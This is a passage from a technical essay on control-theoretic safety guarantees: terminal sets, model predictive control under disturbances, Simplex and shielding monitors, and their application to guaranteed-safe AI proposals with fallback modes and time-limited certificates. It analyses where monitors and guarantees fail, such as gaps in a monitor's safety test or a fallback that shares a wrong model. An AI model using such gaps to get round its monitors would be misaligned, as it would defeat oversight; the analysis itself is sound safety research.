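The brakes limit both accelerations to at least −5, so 1.5(*a*₀ + 5) ≥ 0 and 0.5(*a*₁ + 5) ≥ 0. Adding all three inequalities cancels the accelerations and leaves −2.5 ≥ 0, which is false. The 2.5 is the distance in metres by which the car overshoots under full braking.

Löfberg's test searches for a starting state from which the planner's own best plan leads to a contradiction of this kind. This is a bilevel problem, because the search contains the planner's optimisation. If the search finds such a state, the engineer has a concrete failure to examine, and a proof that none exists certifies the planner. *Once upon a time step* (2023) uses the same lemma to design controllers rather than test them. Its conditions account for disturbances and enforce only that a feasible action exists at the next step.

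Chen and Allgöwer note that their stability guarantee holds even without the terminal constraint if the system settles without any control.

### Softened constraints and slow solvers

In practice, a planner may find no plan that ends in *T*, perhaps because the set is only approximate. Engineers often respond by softening the terminal constraint, so that the planner can violate it but incurs a penalty. If the penalty is large enough, the planner will still meet the constraint whenever it can. When it can't, it chooses the violation with the smallest penalty and continues, but the guarantee no longer holds.

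A penalty alone prevented no failures in the robot-arm experiments by Lunardi and colleagues, and one run shows why. The predicted final state left the learned set after a few steps, but the planner kept optimising, and the first joint hit its limit after about 0.4 seconds. From the same start, another controller began a safe abort when the predicted final state left the set, and it brought the arm to rest.

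Slow solvers are less of a problem in theory, because the shifted plan is already available. Chen and Allgöwer point out that their guarantee needs only a feasible plan, not the best one. A solver can stop at any time if it starts from the shifted plan and keeps it until it finds something better. In *A Method for Input-to-state Stabilization of Low-Complexity Model Predictive Controllers*, Schildbach, Zeilinger and colleagues use the shifted plan to make an unreliable planner for linear systems dependable. At each step, their method blends the planner's output with the shifted plan in the best proportion.

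A gatekeeper for an AI system could work similarly. If the verifier ran out of time on a new plan, the system would finish the last verified plan and then take actions that keep the state in the terminal set. Even if the verifier rejected a new plan, the system would still have a safe one, provided that the world model was accurate and somebody had found a terminal set.

Fast solvers do not always return feasible plans. The solver that Fontanari and colleagues used for their robot arm performs a single iteration per step, so the states it predicts may not be the ones its planned actions would produce. The arm can then break a constraint even though the predicted states satisfy them all. The researchers therefore simulate each plan's actions and check the resulting states before using the plan.

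Jiang and colleagues warn of the same problem with methods that split a large planning problem into smaller ones and stop after a fixed number of rounds. Their own method also uses a fixed number of rounds, but engineers can verify its recursive feasibility before deployment. It handles systems with hundreds of variables, but only if they are linear and have quadratic costs.

For non-linear systems, planning usually leads to non-convex optimisation problems, in which a solver can get stuck at a poor solution. Olucak, de Oliveira and Cunis (2025) note in *Safe-by-Design* that nobody can guarantee how long such a problem will take to solve. Their controller avoids these problems by shrinking the planning horizon to an instant. Before deployment, an engineer computes an invariant set and an estimate of future cost. During operation, the controller chooses the action with the best combination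 of immediate cost and change in estimated future cost, while limiting how fast the state can approach the edge of the set.

When the dynamics are linear in the action, this can be a small convex problem, and the number of iterations needed to solve it can be bounded. Olucak and colleagues prove that the problem has a solution at every state in the set and that the state never leaves the set. They demonstrate the controller on a simulated spacecraft that must make large turns while protecting sensitive instruments such as telescopes.

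A planner with a good enough terminal set needs almost no horizon to stay safe, which is the limiting case of the kernel argument. The difficult computation still has to be done, but it happens before deployment, when a solver can run for as long as necessary and engineers can check the answer.

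## What happens when the world departs from the model

Wind, slopes and worn brakes make a real car depart from the path its model predicts, so the shifted-plan proof no longer applies unchanged. A modified version can still hold if these departures have a known limit and the terminal set allows for the worst of them.

### Disturbances with a known limit

A *disturbance* is an influence on the state that the controller does not choose. A simple example has one variable, *x*, which could be how far the temperature of a chemical reactor is from its target. In each step,

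new *x* = *ax* + *u* + *w*,

where *u* is the heating or cooling that the controller applies and *w* is the disturbance. The factor *a* is above 1, so a deviation grows if nothing corrects it. The action is at most *U* in either direction and the disturbance at most *W*. The controller sees *x* before it picks *u*, but it learns *w* only from the result.

A set is a *robust control-invariant set* if, from every state in it, some permitted action keeps the next state in the set whatever disturbance occurs within the bound. The interval from −*X* to *X* has to pass two tests. Wherever the controller aims, the disturbance can move the state by *W* either way, so *X* must be at least *W*. At the edge, the controller pushes back with *U* while the disturbance pushes outwards with *W*, and the result, *aX* − *U* + *W*, must not exceed *X*. Together these give

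*W* ≤ *X* ≤ (*U* − *W*)/(*a* − 1).

Such an *X* exists only if *U* ≥ *aW*. This condition is also necessary for any other bounded set, because its two outermost points must pass the same tests.

With *a* = 1.05 and *U* = 2, the possible half-widths are as follows.

| Largest disturbance *W* | Smallest half-width | Largest half-width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 1 | 1 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 10 |
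| 1.9 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 1.95 | none | none |

The largest set shrinks steadily as *W* increases to about 1.905, and beyond that no such set exists. When *W* is 1.95, the controller is still stronger than any single disturbance, but a run of worst-case disturbances would drive the temperature away without limit.

A cautious engineer will choose a large *W*, which gives a *sound overapproximation*, a model that allows at least everything the real system can do, and perhaps more. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people in this way. The world model would specify a set of possible behaviours rather than predict what a person will do, and the verifier would have to check the safety specification for all of them. This avoids the need for an accurate simulation of a human being, which would itself be a very powerful AI system. But adding behaviours to the set is like raising *W*, so a sound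 model can allow so many behaviours that no safe set exists for the verifier to find.

### Planning with the corrections included

A planner that fixes all its actions in advance has to allow for disturbances that compound. In the reactor with *W* = 1, they could move the state by up to (1.05ⁿ − 1)/0.05 after *n* steps, which is about 209 after 50 steps. If the temperature must stay within 20 of its target, a 15-step plan of this kind has no solution from any starting state, because the spread alone is 21.6. A longer horizon therefore makes things worse for this planner, although it helped with the car.

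The real controller would never let the deviations grow so large, because it measures the temperature at every step and corrects it. *Tube MPC*, which Mayne, Seron and Raković put into a standard form in 2005, counts those corrections when it plans. The planner chooses a nominal path *z* and planned actions *v* as if there were no disturbances. A fixed feedback rule then adds a correction for the gap between the real state and the nominal one. For the reactor, a suitable rule is

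*u* = *v* − *a*(*x* − *z*).

This rule cancels the old gap, so the new gap is the latest disturbance. The real state stays within 1 of the nominal path, in a "tube" around it. The corrections can use up to 1.05 of the available 2, which leaves 0.95 for the plan. The nominal path must also stay at least 1 inside every limit on the state. With actions of at most 0.95, it can stay within 19 of the target forever. Adding the tube gives 20, the largest robust set in the table, so the method doesn't shrink that set in this example. The shifted-plan proof applies to the nominal path because that path always follows its model exactly.

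In larger systems, a fixed feedback rule can be more cautious than necessary. *Adaptive Robust Model Predictive Control via Uncertainty Cancellation* (Sinha, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) describes a more flexible version in which the planner also chooses how strongly to react to each past disturbance. For linear systems this is still a convex problem, so a solver can reliably find the best plan.

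The tube also has to cover measurement errors. Houska (2023) points out in *Intrinsic Separation Principles* that a controller cannot operate a constrained system safely unless it allows for both these errors and disturbances. Suppose the reactor's thermometer can be wrong by up to 0.2. With the same feedback rule, the tube widens from 1 to 1.21, and the corrections may need 1.48 of the available 2. This method can now hold temperatures forever only if they are within about 11.6 of the target, instead of 20.

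For non-linear systems, the main obstacle is the terminal set. Sinha and colleagues observe that nobody knows how to construct a robust invariant set for an arbitrary non-linear system. They note that some controllers that learn such systems omit the terminal set and offer no rigorous guarantee, while others assume that the set is already known. Their own method covers linear systems with an unknown non-linear part, provided that this part is a weighted sum of known functions. The controller estimates the weights, cancels whatever its actuators can counteract directly, and treats the rest as a bounded disturbance, which in effect reduces *W* before the tube is built. The method still depends on choosing the right functions in advance.

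### Learning without losing the terminal set

A wide allowance for model error makes the terminal set small, which is a reason to improve the model during operation. But a terminal set computed for one model may not be invariant under the next. *Adaptive MPC* can avoid this by keeping a set of possible models and only ever removing models from it.

Suppose the reactor's engineers know only that its growth factor *a* is between 1.02 and 1.10. The terminal set has to work for 1.10, so its half-width is at most 10. The reactor starts a step at 10, the controller applies full cooling, and the next measurement is 7.6. Since the disturbance cannot have lowered the temperature by more than 1, *a* cannot be above 1.06. The terminal set can now extend to about 16.7. The old set is still valid, because it now has to work for fewer values of *a*.

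*Adaptive MPC for Autonomous Lane Keeping* (Bujarbaruah, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) applies this to a simulated car travelling at 30 m/s with an unknown, constant steering error. After each measurement, the controller rules out every steering error that could not have produced the data. The proof of recursive feasibility covers only roads of constant curvature. When the curvature changes, the controller softens its constraints and heavily penalises any violation. The researchers say that treating every possible curvature as a disturbance instead would have imposed very restrictive speed limits.

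A controller can also choose actions partly for the information they will yield. *Active exploration in adaptive model predictive control* (Parsi, Iannelli and Smith, 2020) uses two tubes to do this without endangering the system. The wider one covers every model that the data have not ruled out, and it must satisfy all the constraints. The narrower one is based on a prediction of what the next measurement will add, and it affects only the cost. An experiment that yields no information therefore wastes effort but doesn't break a constraint.

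Both methods assume that the true system is in the initial set of models and doesn't change. If that assumption fails, learning can make the controller less safe. Suppose measurements have narrowed the reactor's growth factor to between 1.02 and 1.03. The terminal set now extends to 33, and the controller may use all of it. Then deposits in the pipes raise the factor to 1.08. From 33, full cooling leaves the reactor at 33.64 even without a disturbance. Under the model, the temperature could be at most 32.99, so the next measurement reveals the error. But with a factor of 1.08, the controller can guarantee to hold the temperature only if it is already within 12.5 of the target. A controller that had learned nothing would have stayed within 10 and would still be safe.

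Bujarbaruah and colleagues suggest resetting the set of models to its original size when somebody suspects a change. A reset restores the guarantee only if the original set contains the true system and the planner can still reach the smaller terminal set that goes with that original set. They also mention that their method could cope with gradual drift given a known limit on how fast the steering error can change. Engineers may know such a limit for a steering column, but it is much harder to give one for systems that contain people, who can change their behaviour in response to the controller.

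### Small risks over many steps

Some disturbances have no sensible upper limit. If an engineer models them with a normal distribution, the state has some chance of leaving any bounded set at every step. If this chance is always at least some ε > 0, given that the state has stayed in the set so far, then the chance of staying for *n* steps is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which tends to zero as *n* grows.

The probability of having stayed within the limits may tend to zero very slowly. For example, suppose a controller returns the temperature exactly to its target every hour, with normally distributed disturbances in between. If the permitted limits are four standard deviations from the target, the first violation comes after 1.8 years on average. At five standard deviations it comes after about 200 years, and at six after about 58,000.

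These figures depend almost entirely on the shape of the distribution. If the engineers know only its mean and variance, the best general bound is Chebyshev's inequality. It allows a disturbance of six standard deviations or more to occur with probability as high as 1 in 36, which would be an average of once every day and a half.

Dalrymple and colleagues instead use the same expression as a lower bound on safety, with ε as an upper bound on model error. Over ten years of hourly steps (87,600 steps), the expression gives about 92% if ε is one in a million and about 0.02% if ε is one in ten thousand. As a lower bound, 0.02% is almost worthless as a guarantee, although the system might be perfectly safe. But if the system's chance of failure really is at least one in ten thousand every hour, failure is almost certain.

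A good record does little to show that ε is small. Suppose a system has run for ten years of hourly steps without failing. If the risk is the same at every step, this shows with 95% confidence only that ε is below about 3.4 in 100,000. That bound guarantees only a 5% chance that the system will run for another ten years without failing.

The risk can change over time. The next table compares two constant risks with two that fall. Each risk is the chance of failure at step *k*, given survival until then.

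| Risk at step *k* | Survival for 10 years of hourly steps | Survival for 100 years | Survival forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.02% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 1 in a million | 92% | 42% | 0 |
| 0.01/*k* | 89% | 87% | 0 |
| 0.01/*k*² | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

In the last row, the risks over infinitely many steps add up to about 0.0164. The chance of ever failing can't exceed this total, so the system has at least a 98.3% chance of surviving forever. In general, if no single step is certain to fail, a system has a positive chance of surviving forever exactly when its risks have a finite sum. The risks of 0.01/*k* have an infinite sum, so that system eventually fails. But its chance of survival would take about 10³⁰ hours to fall to a half, so the difference between the last two rows matters less in practice than the table's final column suggests.

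The risk per step can fall over time for ordinary reasons. Suppose a world model has a 1% chance of being wrong, and any mistake would cause a failure in the first step. If the system survives that step, the risk is zero from then on, so it has a 99% chance of lasting forever. Someone who knew only that the risk per step was at most 1% could guarantee no more than a 37% chance of lasting a hundred steps. Writers on the long-term future also hope for falling risk when they speak of existential security.

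### Where a random system can stay forever

If a system follows fixed rules, its risk can fall only if its state moves towards somewhere safer. Tkachev and Abate (2012), in *Characterization and computation of infinite-horizon specifications over Markov processes*, make this precise for systems whose control law is already fixed, so that only chance determines the next state. They call a set *absorbing* if, from every state in it, the next state is also in it with probability one.

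Their main theorem concerns a closed and bounded region in a system where a small change of state changes the odds for the next step only slightly. If the region contains no absorbing set, the chance of staying in it forever is zero from every starting state. The greatest chance of staying for *n* steps also shrinks at least geometrically, since for some *m*, every further *m* steps multiply it by at most a fixed factor below one.

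One of their case studies has noise in proportion to the state. A special case is

new *x* = 0.5*x* + 0.5*xξ*,

where *ξ* is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution, and *x* must stay between −1 and 1. From any state except zero, a large enough draw breaks the limit. At zero the noise vanishes, so zero on its own is an absorbing set. A system that gets close to zero experiences less noise and tends to get closer still.

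Tkachev and Abate bound the risk along the way by looking for a non-negative function *g* of the state whose expected value never rises from one step to the next. Its values over time form a *supermartingale*. Doob's inequality then limits the chance that *g* ever reaches a level δ to at most *g*(*x*)/δ, where *x* is the starting state. Here *g* can be *x*², whose expected value halves at each step. From 0.1, the chance of ever reaching 1 is at most 0.01, so the system survives forever with a probability of at least 99%. The function *x*⁴ also qualifies, and it raises the bound to 99.99%. The quality of the bound depends on the function used, and for most systems finding one is difficult. The search is easier because the condition that the expected value never rises has to hold only inside the region.

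An absorbing set, like a terminal set in a planner, turns an endless problem into a finite one. Under a somewhat stronger continuity condition, the chance of staying in a region forever equals the chance of reaching its largest absorbing subset without leaving the region first. When that condition fails, as it does in the example, the calculation can stop at a small neighbourhood of the absorbing set, and the supermartingale bound covers the remaining risk.

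A stricter form of the deletion algorithm finds the largest absorbing subset by removing, in each round, every state that has any chance of leaving the states that remain. This is quick when there are finitely many states. For continuous systems, the survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) found no computational method in the literature and listed the task as an open problem. Solving directly for the probability of lasting forever doesn't avoid the difficulty, because the equation for this probability may have more than one solution, depending on whether there are absorbing sets, as Tkachev and Abate show. Zero is always a solution, even when the true probability is one.

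These results cover a fixed control law. *Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets* (2019) studies systems where the controller can choose its inputs, and uses the highest probability, over all control policies, of staying in a set for *N* steps or forever.

Absorbing sets are also fragile. Suppose a system has an absorbing set, and we add a small chance δ at each step of a jump to a random state, possibly outside the region. Tkachev and Abate show that this changes one-step predictions by at most 2δ, but reduces the chance of staying in the region forever to zero from every state, however small δ is. A set may therefore be absorbing only because the model leaves out unlikely events, such as a lorry rolling into a parked car.

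This is a serious limitation for a model fitted to data, because no amount of data can rule out a small enough δ. Tkachev and Abate conclude that a negligible perturbation of such a model can remove its absorbing sets. Accurate predictions are therefore not enough to support a claim that a system will be safe forever. The claim also requires some knowledge of the system's structure, such as a mechanism that makes the noise vanish.

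The practical loss can be small. If δ is one in a trillion per hour, the extra jumps reduce the chance of surviving a century by less than one in a million. A century of safety therefore doesn't require an absorbing set, but without one it requires a very tight bound on the risk per step. The error in a finite calculation also matters more as the horizon grows. In the methods that Tkachev and Abate build on, it grows in proportion to the number of steps.

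### What recursive feasibility means when violations are allowed

*Stochastic MPC* plans for unbounded disturbances by replacing strict constraints with *chance constraints*, which the state must meet with at least a given probability. But a large disturbance can push the real state to a point from which no permitted plan exists. Some earlier methods avoided this problem by assuming bounded disturbances. Others let the planner fail and then recover, which usually meant giving up the strict guarantee.

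*Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback* (Hewing, Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) solves this problem for linear systems. Like tube MPC, its method separates the real state into a nominal path and an error that a fixed feedback rule keeps small. The tube contains the error with a chosen probability at each step, instead of always. Each new plan starts its nominal path at the nominal state the previous plan predicted, not at the measured state. The measurement affects only the objective the plan minimizes. Since disturbances never push the nominal state off the previous plan, the shifted plan is always available.

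Recursive feasibility is a weaker property here than it was for the car. It means the planner will always find a nominal path that satisfies the tightened constraints, but the planner could keep finding such paths after the real car had hit the wall. Safety depends on the chance constraint, which applies to each step separately and uses probabilities calculated from the starting state.

In one example, the temperatures in a four-room building must stay between 20 and 23.5 °C with a probability of at least 90% at each hourly step. A controller could meet this requirement and still leave the building outside the range for an average of 876 hours a year. That may be acceptable for comfort, since a cold room can warm up again. The mathematics also assumes that the system carries on as before after a violation, which is reasonable for a cold room but not for a crashed car.

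Stricter chance constraints quickly reduce the room left for the plan. In a second example, a two-variable system must keep its speed within 3 with a probability of at least 80%. The planner reserves 1.53 of that limit for errors, which leaves a nominal speed of at most 1.47. If the required probability were 99%, with the same feedback rule and normally distributed noise, the reserve would be about 3.08. This exceeds the limit, so no plan would be permitted.

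Hewing and colleagues also tested what happens when the model is wrong. They simulated the second example 1,000 times for each controller, first with a correct model and then with actuators at a fifth of their modelled strength. The table gives the highest share of runs that broke the speed limit at any one step. The specification allowed 20%.

| How the planner uses measurements | Correct model | Weak actuators | Average cost with weak actuators |
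|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 10.3% | 21.7% | 130 |
| In the cost only | 8.0% | 19.8% | 91 |
| To restart the nominal path whenever possible | 6.9% | 11.0% | 146 |
| In the cost, with a penalty for predicted violations | not reported | 11.3% | 117 |

The first controller doesn't use measurements in its plan, but it still applies the feedback rule. The method with guaranteed feasibility is in the second row. Its violations more than doubled when the actuators were weak, because its constraints apply to a nominal path that doesn't account for the weakness. Adding a penalty for predicted violations reduced the rate to 11.3% and kept the theoretical guarantee for a correct model. This test covers one small system, so the exact percentages matter less than the cause. A planner that checks its constraints only against its own predictions can remain feasible while the real system drifts away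 from those predictions.

Later work still uses the method. *Closed-loop analysis of linear stochastic MPC with risk-averse constraints* (2026) checks constraints on a deterministic prediction and uses the latest measurement for the cost, as Hewing and colleagues did. *Stochastic Data-driven Predictive Control of Linear Systems with Sub-Gaussian Disturbances* (2026) combines the two ways of starting a plan. The planner can start from the measured state if the problem is feasible from there, and can otherwise continue along the old nominal path. The chance constraints then hold relative to the last measured state from which the planner found a plan. After a severe disturbance, the guarantee may therefore refer to a state that the system left some time ago, while the controller follows a path planned before the disturbance.

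## Using a fallback controller in place of a computed set

For most non-linear systems, nobody knows how to compute a good terminal set, but engineers can often write a simple controller that brings the system to rest and keeps it there. This *fallback controller* defines a terminal set without anyone having to write it down. The set contains every *recoverable state*, which is a state from which the fallback can keep the system safe from then on.

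A computer checks whether a state is recoverable by simulating the fallback from that state. The state is recoverable if the simulated run meets every constraint and ends in a small set that engineers already know to be safe forever, such as the parked states of a car. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines recoverable states this way, with a fixed limit on how long the fallback may take.

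The recoverable states form a control-invariant set. After one step of the fallback, the rest of the simulated run still leads safely to the known set, so the new state is recoverable too. The fallback therefore supplies the extra action *û* that the shifted-plan proof needs.

This resembles growing a set outward from the parked states, except that the computer checks only the states the system is about to reach and tries only one action in each. It therefore needs no grid, and a single simulated run takes very little computation, even for a seven-joint robot arm.

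However, a poor fallback recovers fewer states. If the car's fallback is full braking, the recoverable states are exactly the braking set. A fallback that brakes at only 2.5 m/s² needs 80 m to stop from 20 m/s, so it cannot stop a car that is 60 m from the wall in time, although full braking could.

### One decision cycle

A program called the monitor sits between the main controller and the system. In each step:

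1. The main controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor simulates that action, followed by the fallback.
3. If the run meets the constraints and ends in the known safe set, the system takes the action. The monitor stores the rest of the run as the new fallback plan.
4. Otherwise the system takes the next action from the last fallback plan that the monitor accepted.

Suppose that the main controller of the car always proposes full acceleration, and that full braking is the fallback.

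| Time | Distance to the wall | Speed | One second of acceleration, then braking | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 60 m | 20 m/s | 25 m past the wall | brake |
| 1 s | 42.5 m | 15 m/s | 15 m past the wall | brake |
| 2 s | 30 m | 10 m/s | 5 m past the wall | brake |
| 3 s | 22.5 m | 5 m/s | stops 5 m short | accelerate |
| 4 s | 15 m | 10 m/s | 20 m past the wall | brake |

The car never hits the wall, although the main controller alone would have hit it within three seconds. The ride is rougher than with the terminal-constraint planner, which coasted for the first second. Coasting would also have passed the monitor's test, but the main controller never proposed it.

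The monitor doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so the main controller can be a neural network. The fallback may never have to run. Llanes, Abate and Coogan (2022), who tested a related method on two quadcopters, describe the fallback as a certificate that continued safety is always possible.

### Simplex and black-box Simplex

The *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in 2001, pairs an unverified main controller with a verified fallback and monitor. Engineers work out in advance the region from which the fallback can still recover the system, and the monitor switches to the fallback before the system leaves that region.

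Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that if the dynamics and constraints are linear, solving a matrix inequality gives both the fallback controller and the switching rule. There is no direct method for non-linear systems, which they say has kept Simplex from wider use.

*Black-box Simplex* does not need a verified fallback. An unverified second controller proposes a sequence of commands that starts with the main controller's command. The monitor accepts the sequence only if it is "permanently safe", meaning that the constraints hold under any disturbance within the bound while the system carries out the sequence and then repeats the last command forever. If the sequence fails the test, or the test takes too long, the system continues with its stored sequence.

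Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system is then safe whatever either controller proposes, as long as the system starts with a permanently safe sequence and the monitor accepts only such sequences. They also prove that the monitor never interferes if the main controller always leaves the system recoverable, the second controller always finds a permanently safe sequence when one exists, and the monitor always recognises that sequence as permanently safe.

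The architecture was tested on simulated F-16s flying towards each other across a circle. The second controller used neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which was designed for encounters between two aircraft. The monitor required the aircraft to stay at least 1,500 feet apart.

| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, black-box Simplex |
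|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks were safe on their own, but they sent the aircraft on much larger detours than necessary. The run with 15 aircraft had 240 variables, far too many for any grid-based computation.

Computing speed could be a problem in a real cockpit. The laptop used in the experiments simulated one aircraft 55 times faster than real time. If it simulated 15 aircraft in turn, it would cover about seven seconds of flight in each two-second decision step, whereas flying straight across the circle takes nearly two minutes. Checks that had to look more than seven seconds ahead would not finish in time. The aircraft would still be safe because they would follow their stored commands, but the main controller would have little influence.

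The safety theorem depends on the test for permanent safety, because a simulation covers only a finite time. For the F-16s, the monitor checks that every pair of aircraft has been moving apart for several seconds while flying almost level. If the aircraft then fly straight at constant speed, they will keep moving apart forever. This inference is sound in a model without mountains, other traffic or fuel limits.

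A second case study, with small robots on a plane, uses a weaker test. The robots must stay at least 1.7 units apart. At the end of a sequence each robot continues in a straight line, and the monitor checks that the lines ahead of them do not cross. But suppose one robot is heading east at speed 1, and another, 10 units further east and half a unit north, is moving north at speed 0.01. Their lines don't cross, yet ten time units later the robots are only 0.6 units apart. In the reported run with 12 robots, the monitor overruled the main controller ten times and the closest approach was 1.724 units, so the gap in the test caused no violation. It would still invalidate the theorem, which assumes a correct monitor.

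### Predictive safety filters and shielding

Wabersich and Zeilinger use model predictive control as the fallback. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) describes an early version of their *predictive safety filter*. Before the system takes a learned controller's action, an optimiser looks for a permitted plan from the state the action would lead to. If it finds one, the system takes the action; otherwise, the system follows the model predictive controller from its current state.

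With the same horizon and terminal set, this filter can recognise every state from which a fixed fallback could recover, and usually more, because the optimiser can choose any sequence of actions. But engineers must still supply a terminal set, and the optimiser must find a plan quickly. Bastani notes that the work had focused on linear systems, for which constrained planning is tractable.

Bastani's own method, *model predictive shielding*, replaces the optimiser with a simulation. Its fallback starts with a recovery policy, which can be another neural network and is meant to bring the system close to a resting state. A simple feedback rule then holds it there. Engineers prove in advance only that the feedback rule works in a small region around the resting state. During operation, the monitor simulates one action of the learned controller followed by up to *N* steps of the fallback, and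 accepts the action if the simulated run reaches that region safely.

The test problem was a simulated cart that had to move to the right while balancing a pole within 0.15 radians of upright. Bastani trained the learned controller on runs of 200 steps. Over 200 steps, it was safe in all 100 test runs with or without the shield, and the unshielded cart travelled further. Over 1,000 steps, the shielded controller remained safe throughout, but the unshielded one was almost never safe, even though it had been safe in every 200-step test.

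Bastani also tried a shield without the recovery policy. The system was just as safe but hardly moved, because it could never leave the small region around rest. The method assumes known dynamics without disturbances and accurate perception of obstacles. The proof for the region around rest also requires polynomial dynamics. Where the dynamics are not polynomial, Bastani substitutes a close approximation, so the theoretical guarantee no longer holds.

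### Choosing when to switch

Shielding tests only what happens if the fallback takes over after one step, so it can reject an action that would be safe if the fallback took over later. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s, 15 m from a level crossing that is 10 m wide, with no train due. It needs 10 m to stop. If it drives on for one second and then brakes, it stops on the tracks, so a shield with one-second steps rejects driving on, and the car brakes at once. If it drives on for two seconds before braking, it stops 5 m beyond the crossing.

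*gatekeeper* (Agrawal, Chen and Panagou, 2022) presents a monitor that looks for such later switches. The monitor shares a name with the AI gatekeeper in the original ARIA plan, but it is a small program for robots. It simulates the main controller's plan up to some switching time and the fallback after that, then commits to the run with the latest switching time that passes the test. If no run passes, the robot continues with the last committed trajectory.

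The car on the crossing has to complete its plan, because the fallback alone would strand it on the tracks. Similarly, an AI system's monitor needs a fixed plan to simulate, and the system must not abandon that plan while it is in a state the fallback cannot recover from.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that the robot remains safe for all future time, even though each simulation covers a finite period. They assume that a fallback and a safe set for it exist at every update, that the robot's tracking errors are bounded, and that everything the sensors classify as safe is safe. They also assume that new information never makes a region already classified as safe unsafe, which would be false if a lorry pulled out unexpectedly.

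To allow for disturbances, the planned trajectory must stay at least *R* from danger, where *R* is the largest possible tracking error. The fallback's safe set must be at least *R* + *r* from danger, where *r* bounds the error in the robot's estimate of its own state. Without the extra *r*, a robot that had retreated to the safe set would still be safe, but it might never have enough room to start a new plan.

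The main example is a simulated helicopter that maps the edge of a growing wildfire with an initial perimeter of 16 km. The fallback is to fly directly away from the fire, faster than the fire can spread, so the safe set moves outwards over time. In a 50-minute simulation, the original planner became unsafe when used alone but remained safe with gatekeeper. A rival planner became trapped in a pocket of the fire front. Checking ten switching times took a median of 3.4 ms. The helicopter's model has no variable for fuel, so safety for "all future time" lasts only until the tank is empty.

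Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts the main controller's action whenever shielding does. They also compare both with *backup control barrier functions*, a method that changes the main controller's action as little as possible to keep the state recoverable. In one test, a robot had to travel along a corridor that an obstacle repeatedly swept through. The obstacle was as wide as the corridor and twice as fast as the robot, so the only refuge was a side pocket. In another test, a car drove along a motorway with a moving obstacle in the next lane. Each figure is an average over five runs.

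| Method | Main controller in charge, corridor | Reached the goal, corridor | Main controller in charge, motorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup barrier functions | 28.8% | no | 60.8% |
| Shielding | 55.3% | no | 67.5% |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 100% |

The robots that failed stayed safe but kept retreating to the pocket. In the corridor, each gatekeeper check took 10.86 ms, compared with 1.31 ms for shielding. Testing all the switching times in parallel cut gatekeeper's time to 1.30 ms. Kim and colleagues warn that gatekeeper's advantage disappears if the search horizon is too short, and that all three methods depend on a good fallback and an accurate model. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) adds bounds on how far gatekeeper's trajectories can fall short of the best possible ones.

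*R3R* (2025) extends gatekeeper to groups of robots. Each robot broadcasts its committed trajectory, including its fallback, and other robots check their new plans against it. This keeps the group safe without a central controller, as long as every robot follows the trajectory it broadcast.

The architectures differ mainly in what engineers must establish before deployment and what the monitor must establish during operation.

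| Architecture | Established in advance | Checked during operation |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | The fallback is safe from every state in a known region | The system will not leave the region |
| Black-box Simplex | The monitor's test for permanent safety is correct | The whole proposed sequence is permanently safe |
| Predictive safety filter | The terminal set is control-invariant | A plan from the next state reaches the terminal set |
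| Model predictive shielding | A feedback rule holds the system near rest | The fallback reaches that region after one more action |
| gatekeeper | The fallback holds the system in its safe set | The fallback reaches that set after some switching time |

Every row includes a claim about an unlimited future. In every row except the original Simplex, that claim only has to cover the end of a run, when the system is at rest or doing something simple.

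### Deploying an AI system for a limited period

The finite deployment periods that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for advanced AI would work similarly. If nobody had verified the AI system for the next period by the end of the current one, operations would shut down or move to a safe mode.

Critics of guaranteed-safe AI doubted that trustworthy guarantees could cover long periods. Supporters replied in 2025 that the achievable length is an open question, but that even fairly short guarantees would help a lot. A shorter period is easier to verify but leaves less time to verify the next one, so the best length depends on the application.

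The supporters cited black-box Simplex as an example. As they described it, a verifier only has to show that the system will remain recoverable for about two more steps, not that the main controller will always be safe, because the fallback can take over before the system leaves the recoverable states. They concluded that being limited to short horizons would not weaken the approach much.

The system stays safe forever, however short the periods are, if each certificate shows that the constraints hold throughout its period and that the fallback can keep the system safe indefinitely from the state at the end. If the fallback might have to take over earlier, there must also be a safe plan for doing so at every moment. The next period then begins with either a new certificate of the same kind or the fallback, so the same reasoning applies as for the shifted plan.

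Without the second part, the argument fails, as the car's valid two-second certificate showed.

The supporters' two-step check fits the original Simplex better than the black-box version. The check assumes that somebody already knows which states are recoverable, and recoverability is a claim about an unlimited future. The black-box version, by Mehmood and colleagues, doesn't require that knowledge in advance, but its monitor has to establish permanent safety for every sequence it accepts. In both versions, the long-horizon problem has moved from the main controller to the fallback.

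Using a fallback controller can save a lot of work. It is much easier to prove that a car can brake and stay parked than to prove that a neural network will drive safely for ten years. The proof for the fallback also remains valid when developers replace the main controller, which matters when AI models change every few months. But this only helps if the fallback is simple to analyse, and a power grid or a supply chain can't be safely stopped the way a car can.

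The same reply also uses Simplex to answer doubts about safety specifications. It argues that the main controller only has to keep the system recoverable, which is a simpler requirement. But a state is recoverable only if the fallback can meet the safety constraints from there, so somebody still has to write those constraints down. The architecture only removes the need to specify good behaviour beyond them.

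### When the model is wrong

Another critic asked why a system with a real guarantee would need runtime monitoring. Supporters answer that every guarantee is relative to a world model, and a monitor can detect when observations depart from that model. The system would then fall back to a more conservative policy.

Relying on the fallback works only if it remains safe when the model is wrong. If engineers used the same model to decide which states are recoverable, the alarm is also a reason to doubt the fallback. For example, the first hard braking may reveal that a car's brakes are weaker than the model assumes, but by then a car at the edge of the braking set can no longer stop in time.

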